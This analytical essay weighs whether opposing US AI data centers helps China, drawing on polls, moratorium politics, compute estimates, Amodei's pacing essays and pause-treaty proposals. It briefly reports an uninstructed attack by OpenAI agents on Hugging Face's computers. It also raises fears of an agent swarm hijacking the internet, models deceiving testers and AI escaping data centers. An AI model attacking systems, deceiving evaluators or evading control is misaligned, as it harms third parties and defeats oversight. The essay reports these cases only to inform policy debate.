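# The US–China race objection to opposing American AI data centers

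## Who opposes American AI data centers and what limits they seek

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), a summary of research by the Pew Research Center, counts more than 3,000 in operation in the United States as of February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. For decades, data centers mostly served websites, e-mail and company records. An AI data center holds racks of specialized chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, along with the power lines, generators and cooling equipment the chips need.

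During 2025 and 2026, data centers became one of the most disputed projects a company can propose to an American town. People who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about whether to join the campaigns against them. Some want to join because fewer data centers might mean slower AI, while others think joining would mainly help China.

### What the chips are for

"Compute" is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to build and run AI models. Building a model is called training. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words.

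A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). For illustration, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 9,500 years to do this, while a hundred thousand of them wired together would need about five weeks. Developers have kept buying chips because they have found that using more compute to train larger models on more data produces more capable models fairly reliably. Demand is heaviest for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

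Inference means running the finished model, for users or for other AI work such as writing code and testing ideas for the next model. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the model above uses a few seconds of one chip's time. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would use as much compute in two months as the whole training run did. The same building can often handle both training and inference. A limit on construction therefore cannot target only the training of a dangerous model, because a company that runs short of chips decides for itself which work to cut.

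Planners usually measure a data center's size by the electricity it draws, in megawatts. One megawatt is roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* that one of the largest projects, a 9,000-megawatt site in Utah, would use more electricity than the entire state does now. The investor backing it, Kevin O'Leary, has since said he will halve the site's footprint.

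### Who objects, and why

Local opposition to data centers began before it drew national attention. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a struggle that Black environmental organizers had waged for years, and anger over utility costs and pollution. The call for a national halt is much newer. In October 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide moratorium, a legal halt to new construction or permits for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. One of the group's directors recalled that most people dismissed the idea out of hand, according to *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, a Washington Post report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In December, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, endorsed the moratorium. He was probably the first member of Congress to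 do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025), and he spoke about jobs and children's development without mentioning the climate.

Public opposition grew quickly in the same months. In polls by the news outlet Heatmap, summarized by Futurism, the share of Americans opposed to a data center near their home rose from 42 percent in September 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026 and about 70 percent by June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports an increase from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July.

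The level of opposition is harder to determine than its direction. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent of Americans already opposed a local AI data center in March 2026, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. The two March figures probably differ partly because the polls offered different answer choices. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, whereas Gallup's supporters and opponents together make up nearly everyone.

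Majorities in every party group told Gallup they were opposed. The parties differ more in intensity, with 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed, compared with 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans. Pew first asked about particular harms in January 2026, and asked again in July and August. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the January answers by party, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the later results.

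| Percent saying data centers are "mostly bad" for | Democrats, January | Republicans, January | All adults, January | All adults, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 50 | 31 | 39 | 54 |
| Home energy costs | 44 | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Quality of life nearby | 37 | 24 | 30 | 49 |
| Local jobs | 18 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Local tax revenue | 15 | 10 | 12 | 21 |

Republicans have since become more negative too. By August, 42 percent of them saw harm to the quality of life nearby, and 54 percent said a new data center in their area would make them uncomfortable, compared with 68 percent of Democrats, according to the same Pew survey as reported in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026). Politico found a wider gap when it asked about a site within three miles of home. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 53 percent objected, compared with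 33 percent of Donald Trump's voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Still, prominent critics come from both the left and the right. Sanders and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon both attack AI as a threat to working people, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has backed a package of measures on data centers, while President Trump supports building them.

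When Gallup let people give their reasons in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, with water and energy each named by 18 percent. Sixteen percent named pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for better uses, and a similar share mentioned money, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Among people who wanted a data center nearby, 55 percent cited jobs, but Ben Green, who studies the politics of technology at the University of Michigan, told Rogelberg that the buildings bring their neighbors "really close to zero benefits."

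### Four scales of limit

"Opposing data centers" can mean anything from a zoning vote to an act of Congress, and the consequences for China differ accordingly.

The smallest limit is a local refusal, which binds one town and leaves the developer free to try the next county. On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). In 13 of those 40, they rejected a measure that favored data centers. The other 27 measures passed, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Two of the 27 were only statements of opinion. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and several towns there banned only data centers above 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). More than 100 local governments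 had bans or restrictions by August, counting those passed by councils as well as by voters, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods.

Legislators introduced data center moratorium bills in 15 states during the 2025–26 sessions, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026), but governors have imposed most of the pauses. New York's pause, in July 2026, was the first to cover a whole state. Maine's legislature approved one earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

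Texas followed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told the state's utility commission and grid operator to approve no more data centers until they had audited every one in the queue for a grid connection. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) distinguishes this pause from a ban. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes as one of a series of escalating moves before the November election. The grid operator has said its audit could last until December, according to *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits* (Lee, 2026). A state pause like this temporarily stops the largest projects but does not restrict building in other states.

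A national moratorium would remove that way out. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction until the federal government had rules to make AI safe and spread its wealth. The Post's reporters thought the bill was almost certain to fail. But in a May 2026 poll of registered voters, 49 percent supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent opposed it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The pollster, Milltown Partners, advises AI companies, and its respondents were unusually accepting of a data center near home (38 percent in favor, 34 percent against), so a hostile sample is unlikely to explain the support for a moratorium.

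The widest limit combines a national moratorium on data center construction with a ban on chip exports. A moratorium alone would leave existing data centers running, and chip companies could still sell abroad the chips that new American buildings would have housed. The buyers might be in Europe or in an authoritarian host, which is an undemocratic state where a data center is located and whose laws apply to it. The United States has used export controls, which are government limits on selling chips or the machines that make them to other countries, to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It has changed the terms several times. An export ban that accompanied a moratorium could reach well beyond China.

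### Why people worried about catastrophe are interested

The catastrophe in question is usually loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Pause advocates want developers to halt or slow work on frontier AI until someone can show that it is safe. The campaigns appeal to them because data centers are easier to restrict than software, which spreads easily and out of sight. A frontier training run takes a great many chips, and the chips need a site, a grid connection and usually a permit. A council or a governor can refuse these, and many voters already want them to for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

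Sanders told the Post that his bill is meant to slow AI and give Congress time to debate safeguards. He has also posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction.

Most opponents seem to want something else. Over the four months in which Annenberg recorded a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers, expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly, and neither did the share (68 percent) who thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Heavy users of AI, who are more hopeful about the technology, opposed local data centers about as often as people who never used it (60 percent against 64 percent). However, only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, and Axios concludes that data centers have become a stand-in for a broader anger about AI. But that anger is largely about jobs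 and costs, and people can resent the costs an industry imposes on them without knowing of a data center nearby.

Opponents have different motives, so different things would satisfy them. "Data centers must pay their own way, protect our grid and water," Abbott said when he widened the Texas pause. A company could address many of the complaints in Gallup's survey by building its own power plant, recycling its cooling water and keeping the noise down, all without reducing the compute it adds. Pause advocates who join a local campaign may therefore lose their allies once the developer improves its offer.

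Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has blamed "foreign-directed propaganda" for the resistance to data centers and called it an attack on American competitiveness, and O'Leary has accused China directly. Rogelberg notes that neither offered concrete evidence, and Green advises doubters to attend a town meeting. But China could gain from the opposition even if it did nothing to cause it, which worries safety researchers who think in terms of national security.

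People who raise the race objection argue that limits on American data centers would move compute to authoritarian countries or shrink the American lead, which is the number of months Chinese developers need to match what American developers can do today. They add that if advanced AI is as dangerous as pause advocates believe, it matters even more that China's government does not get the strongest systems first.

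Pause advocates reply that the race makes loss of control over AI more likely, and that such a disaster would also harm the country that won. They argue that if one country slows down without first securing its rival's promise to do the same, this can lead to limits that each accepts on condition that the other keeps them too.

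## The case that limiting American data centers helps China

Most people who raise the race objection do it in a sentence or two and leave some steps out. With the steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. Compute drives frontier capability, so developers with more chips build better models.
2. Limits on American data centers either cut the compute available to American developers or move it to other countries.
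3. China does not slow down in return.
4. The lead matters, and losing months of it does serious harm.
5. Nothing the United States gains at home from the limits makes up for that harm.

Anyone who supports the limits has to reject at least one of the five premises. Later sections test the premises about lost compute, relocation, China's response and the lead. The premise about gains at home is harder to test because it also depends on how likely loss of control is, which people disagree about even apart from the debate over data centers.

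### From chips to capability

The premise about compute has broad support. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models in a May 2026 paper on competition with China. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its claims alone are weak evidence, but writers without that commercial interest agree. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that the United States had about ten times China's compute. He estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models.

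If every doubling of compute is worth about the same amount of time, his estimate implies that halving American compute would set the US back by roughly four to seven months, and cutting it by a tenth would set it back by roughly two to five weeks.

More chips also speed up AI research itself, now that AI systems do some of it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because research does not divide neatly among more workers. The premise is probably true, but with diminishing returns, so a country that loses some of its chips loses a smaller share of its research speed.

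Objectors often say a moratorium would both shrink American compute and send it abroad, but a single canceled data center can have only one of these effects. If the developer builds in Malaysia instead of Virginia, an American company still has the chips and the American lead hardly changes. The worry is then what the host government might do with a site on its territory. If the developer builds nowhere, no authoritarian host gains anything, but American developers have less compute.

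Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, expects that an American moratorium would mostly move data center construction to other countries. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons programs, which depend on rare materials that governments can control. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and all of these except the most advanced chips are available in many countries. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, companies kept building elsewhere in the region. Purser thinks the United States would also lose the leverage it has over data centers on its own soil.

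Purser also doubts that a moratorium would do much to slow AI, and other objectors agree. Companies would spend their money on getting more research out of the chips they already had, or on power plants for when construction resumed, so a year's freeze might delay the frontier by only a few months. But if a moratorium barely slows American developers, it also does little to help Chinese ones. Objectors therefore need to be careful when arguing both that a moratorium would be useless and that it would help China. They can do so consistently by arguing that it would set American developers back a few months, and that this loss would outweigh any benefit of the delay.

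Objectors spend the least effort defending the premise that China would keep developing AI regardless. Even Bauschard (2026), a sharp critic of race thinking, accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues.

Still, China might slow down without choosing to. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind, copies or steals American advances, and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. He thinks most technical advances in one country quickly reach the other. If the US slowed down, China would have fewer American discoveries to use, so a six-month American delay might shorten the American lead by less than six months. The more China relies on those discoveries, the less the lead would shrink.

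### Three reasons to want a lead

One reason to want a lead in AI is military. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay, predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons." Authoritarian rulers could use it to conquer other countries and to enforce total control at home. People who hold this view think a larger lead is safer and see no good time to give any of it up.

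A lead also gives whoever holds it time to be careful. The same essay warns that when two sides are nearly level, each neglects caution for fear that the other will get there first. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for six months to fix a model that deceives its testers and still be ahead when it resumes. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. This argument therefore supports saving the lead for when caution matters most, rather than always going as fast as possible. Objectors who make it complain that a moratorium would use up the lead early and on the wrong thing.

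Purser also thinks the United States could use its considerable control over the supply of high-end chips to win international cooperation on safety. The Sanders bill would instead withhold computing infrastructure from countries that lack comparable AI regulations. Since the bill's own demands include union labor and protection from higher electricity rates, Purser objects that it would use up American bargaining power on domestic causes that unwilling partners have no reason to share.

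That is a fair complaint about the bill's export rules, but it has little to do with construction. American leverage comes from chips and the machines that make them, and a town in Ohio doesn't reduce that leverage by refusing a building permit. A moratorium might even give the government more chips to bargain over, because fewer would be installed in American data centers.

These reasons lead to different policies. A general would want the longest possible lead, a safety researcher would want to use up some of it, and a negotiator would offer to trade part of it. The negotiator also has to assume that a rival who is falling behind becomes more willing to sign an agreement. But Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the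 advantage became permanent.

### Who makes the argument

Politicians mostly argue from competition. Interior Secretary Burgum's complaint about American competitiveness would apply even if AI weren't dangerous and the chips only brought growth and better weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a more serious concern. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, approvingly cites Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

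Other objectors share pause advocates' fear. Some of them want a treaty that bans superintelligence, with international monitoring of the compute in data centers, but oppose an American moratorium because it would bind only one side. If somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, they would prefer a company with alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, in a country with a free press and a government that answers to voters.

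These objectors think a Chinese lead would be bad partly because it would make loss of control more likely. They therefore need evidence that Chinese developers would be more careless than American ones. A politician who worries about market share doesn't need that evidence, but has a weaker response to pause advocates, who think avoiding a catastrophe is worth losing some market share.

### What a moratorium would buy

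Purser and Amodei both ask what anyone would do with the time gained from a pause, which is a hard question for supporters of the Sanders bill. The bill would halt construction until Congress passed laws requiring government review of AI products before release, policies against job displacement, protection from higher electricity rates, a community veto over data centers, an end to subsidies for them, and union labor. Only the product review clearly bears on loss of control, and Congress could require it without stopping construction.

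The bill would also stop more than frontier AI. It covers sites used to develop AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that delivers at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers. Purser points out that some ordinary corporate and cloud data centers meet that second test, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. Some of the harm would fall on online banking and video streaming, with no effect on frontier models in either country.

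Purser wants Congress to govern the technology directly, through a government institute with the power to test frontier models, protection for employees who report dangers, and strict export controls on chips. An advocate of the moratorium might reply that Congress has had years to do these things, and that a halt would give the industry a reason to want them done.

Delay could also be useful even if Congress did nothing with it. Some safety-minded opponents of the moratorium concede that a delay of six to twelve months might leave the most important decisions to the next president, who they expect would handle them better.

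They worry more that voters will come to see AI safety as another left-wing environmental cause, an impression that every later proposal to regulate compute would have to overcome. Purser shares the worry but admits the effect is hard to predict, because the bill might also prompt Republicans to think harder about AI. The opposition among Republican voters and Abbott's pause in Texas weaken this concern somewhat.

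### Cheap rules and valuable chips

Alexander thinks the United States can take many precautions with AI and still compete with China, as long as it chooses ones that place little burden on AI companies. He means laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report bad results to the government.

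He estimates the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits that already run them, METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure nearer to 1 percent. Outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next, might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times.

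Several of these inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the rules added 20 percent to the cost of training, ten times Alexander's estimate, the advantage would still be more than eightfold.

Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add about 10 times as much, and if Washington let American companies sell China advanced chips, about twice as much. The projections date from 2025, and Washington's rules have changed since, but the differences between these scenarios are large enough that the point holds even if the figures are well off. Alexander finds it strange that some of the people who most loudly cited China as a reason to oppose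 safety rules, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted to loosen the export controls.

The same test applies to people who cite China as a reason to oppose a data center moratorium. If they fear a Chinese lead, they should want to keep American chips out of China at least as much as they want to build data centers in the United States.

Purser and Alexander disagree about how long export controls can work. Purser thinks they protect the American position for now but over time push China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. Alexander answers this kind of worry by saying that China is determined to be self-sufficient whatever Washington sells it, and that Chinese models have so far shown no advantage in efficiency.

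He also suspects safety rules might help the United States in the race. Security measures that keep an AI system from escaping a data center also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. If Washington took safety seriously, it might strengthen people in China who want their own government to do the same. Modest rules now could also prevent much harsher ones after an accident.

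This calculation favors the safety rules because they leave construction alone, so it doesn't justify a national moratorium. Alexander says most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and he quotes the campaign group Pause AI to that effect. A data center limit that applied only to the United States would have to pass the same test, and the result would depend on the limit's size. A town that turns away one campus probably sets American developers back no more than the safety rules would, even if they never find another site. A complete national halt would stop the United States from adding capacity at home while China kept adding its own, and the American advantage would shrink for as long as the halt lasted.

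### Slowing research without giving up chips

Amodei has made the best-known attempt to combine a slowdown with a race. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being instructed to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally badly behaved swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

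He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he believes, researchers can learn a great deal from models, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents.
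- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verification.

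Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone, and asked governments to make its competitors follow. The other two steps require partners.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. So if the lead were eight months, American companies could slow down by at most eight months for the sake of caution.

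Under that rule, anything that lengthens the lead also allows more caution, which explains why Amodei's essay about slowing down contains so many measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers in other countries. Shultz adds two more requests, for tighter security at AI companies and for action against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Beijing called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", but for Amodei the slowdown depends on denying China chips.

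Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that, it would stop. He still wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

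In the November essay, Amodei also responds to people who think China leaves no room for caution. According to Mowshowitz's summary (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026), Amodei says the United States has other ways to restrain China, must balance the fear of China against the need for safety, and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

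Since September, Anthropic has gone a little further on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much he thinks one company can do if its competitors don't do the same.

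Amodei does believe that one company's restraint can spread to others. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and rival employers then copy it. Pause advocates hope for something similar between countries. Amodei can doubt this without contradicting himself, because his mechanism depends on recruits and customers who could go elsewhere. An American construction ban would not cause the Chinese government to lose engineers to Washington, so the job market provides little evidence of how Beijing would respond.

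Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs use for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He thinks the United States can accept slower research because its advantage lies much more in compute, where it leads by about nine to one, than in research, where it leads by a few months. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States also uses half a unit for research, its research goes no faster than China's. It then has 8.5 units left to run AI across the economy and the military, while China has half a unit, which is an advantage of 17 to 1.

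Probably the best argument a safety-minded person can make against limiting data centers is that a large surplus of chips would let the United States slow its most dangerous research and speed up again if a rival got close. If the country had stopped building, it would be less able to do this, because a data center takes years to plan, connect and construct.

However, the argument depends on companies agreeing to leave some of their research capacity unused, or on a government requiring it. A pause advocate who expects neither will see the growing stock of chips as a danger, since any developer that changed its mind could start using them all at once. Amodei's plan has also drawn the race objection. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raised it within days, although the plan doesn't ban construction or stop training.

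### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States has to keep up with China, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in. A country can be first on model benchmarks but behind in robotics, cyber defense or getting AI into its factories and hospitals, and a lead in models may vanish with the next release. He cares about whether a difference in capability changes what one country can do to the other. Amodei gives the example of AI-driven drones, but Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, which a better model doesn't provide by itself.

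ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes the same complaint, comparing Anthropic's writing on China to religious doctrine that is held with great confidence and closed to contrary evidence.

The best answer to Bauschard is that China is already good at many of the things he says a country needs besides good models, above all manufacturing. Alexander expects China to do best at applying AI, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. He describes a Chinese plan to win with weaker models built into robots, drones and missile targeting. If that is right, the United States would need better models to make up for its weaker factories, and a Chinese lead in models would add to the strengths China already has.

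Cyberattacks are a second answer, since they need no minerals or assembly lines. Bauschard himself says China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or counter. The swarm that Amodei fears would have roughly that ability, and a government that could direct it could use it as a weapon. Recursive self-improvement could also make a lead last. If better models speed up work on their successors, a small lead could grow where it would once have disappeared with the next release.

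Bauschard's other main criticism is that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet when he discusses China he seems to assume that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both outcomes. He says that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, and that even if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily.

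American projects also risk losing control of AI. Amodei says that American companies are "carefully preventing" this, which Shultz calls patently untrue, given OpenAI's recent admissions about its models' behavior. Shultz also objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about the risk. The critics are right about American companies. An American company's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. If neither country can control its most advanced systems, it matters much less which one builds them first.

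Bauschard also asks how large a lead would have to be, and how long it would have to last, before it became dangerous. Amodei's rule is only a partial answer, because it treats the point at which China pulls ahead as the danger. If the American lead is longer than three months, a three-month delay would still leave the United States ahead. Opponents of data center limits therefore have to show either that a moratorium would delay the United States by more than its lead, or that losing earlier months of the lead would be nearly as harmful as losing the last one.

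## The case that American limits can lead to mutual ones

Pause advocates accept more of the race objection than its supporters tend to notice. Most doubt that the United States could stop alone for long, and their published proposals are mainly for treaties. They disagree with objectors about whether American restraint would make a treaty more likely.

### What pause advocates ask for

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants governments to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, until developers know how to make them safe. PauseAI (2024) would apply the halt to any model with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take twelve times the compute limit, so the proposal would stop all frontier training.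 An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would decide when training could resume.

PauseAI says individual countries should pause immediately, especially the United States, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it also says nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. When asked about China, it answers that its main demand is an international pause and that China would have to sign too. It therefore defends an American pause only as a first step toward an international one.

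The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, is more pessimistic about one country stopping first. Its governance team writes that if the leading country halted alone, the second would "simply catch up and then continue development as before." The team proposes an agreement that the United States and China would both join early. ControlAI, another campaign group, has proposed a treaty plan called *A Narrow Path*. *Local detours on a narrow path* predicts that the plan would struggle in China. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the plan, also helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban AI systems above a set amount of compute.

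*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an Astral Codex Ten post, defends more fully Scott Alexander's point that most pause advocates want a mutual pause. The post is an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent. The supporter cites David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. If critics can name someone who wants America to stop alone, the supporter promises to criticize that person just as hard.

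Sanders is a reasonable candidate, since his bill would stop American construction whatever China did. But PauseAI wants a different kind of halt. Alexander's supporter would stop the training of new models and let people keep using existing ones. The Sanders bill would let companies train any model they liked on the chips they already had, but stop them from building more capacity to serve their users. Pause advocates who campaign for the bill hope it will lead to the kind of limit their own organizations would have designed.

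### Why one country might go first

The reply starts from the claim that loss of control harms everyone, whoever builds the system. The treaty proposal *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* rests on the premise that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth threatens people everywhere. If that premise is true, a country gains very little by building superintelligence first.

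Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, develop this argument most fully. They think a race could end with the United States losing it, with a war, or with nobody in control of the winning system. Much as Bauschard warned, a country might start a war by acting before its rival's advantage became permanent. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves less time and money for safety research and encourages secrecy. Developers may also loosen safeguards that slow them down.

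Rendall and colleagues also criticize the recommendation in *The Free World Must Prevail* to build a lead and then spend part of it on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington would choose to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice, since it has announced that it wants AI dominance but has shown little concern for alignment. This is a good reply to objectors who want to save the lead for later, but pause advocates have a similar problem because they need the American government to negotiate and keep a treaty.

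A danger that everyone shares justifies American restraint only if that restraint changes what China does. MIRI points out that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution. It even says, as an objector might, that a partial halt can raise the risk, because careful countries slow down while careless ones race ahead.

American limits might lead to mutual ones partly by example, since a country that has slowed down can ask others to do the same without hypocrisy. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but the American and Chinese governments did not. China could easily object that Amodei wanted it to cooperate on safety while the United States denied it chips. Chinese leaders would find it harder to dismiss a request from a country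 that had stopped building data centers. But they might still attribute the halt to American voters' anger about electricity bills and feel no obligation to do the same.

American limits could also show politicians in both countries that a government can refuse the AI industry and stay in power. Evidence for this has grown quickly. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call the backlash against data centers crucial to the Democrats' midterm victories. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, now wants a national moratorium, and the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace has supported one in her state, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. PauseAI argues that a civic movement would make government action on AI more likely to succeed.

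As a claim about American politics, this is probably the best-supported part of the reply. A foreign government would learn less from it about AI, since most opponents of data centers want lower bills and quieter neighborhoods. That government might also have trouble telling whether construction had slowed because of restraint or a bad market. MacCarthy and Klaus blame the fall in AI stocks on doubts about revenue, citing an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If construction slows because investors have lost confidence, the United States will not have made a concession for China to match.

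Finally, the United States can offer other countries access to chips in exchange for accepting limits. MIRI notes that American companies design the vast majority of advanced AI chips, that TSMC makes almost all of them, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The coalition MIRI proposes would give members access to its computing clusters and help with costs. It would deny chips to countries that stayed outside and block imports of their AI services. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, those countries' supply would shrink over time. If one of them kept working toward superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

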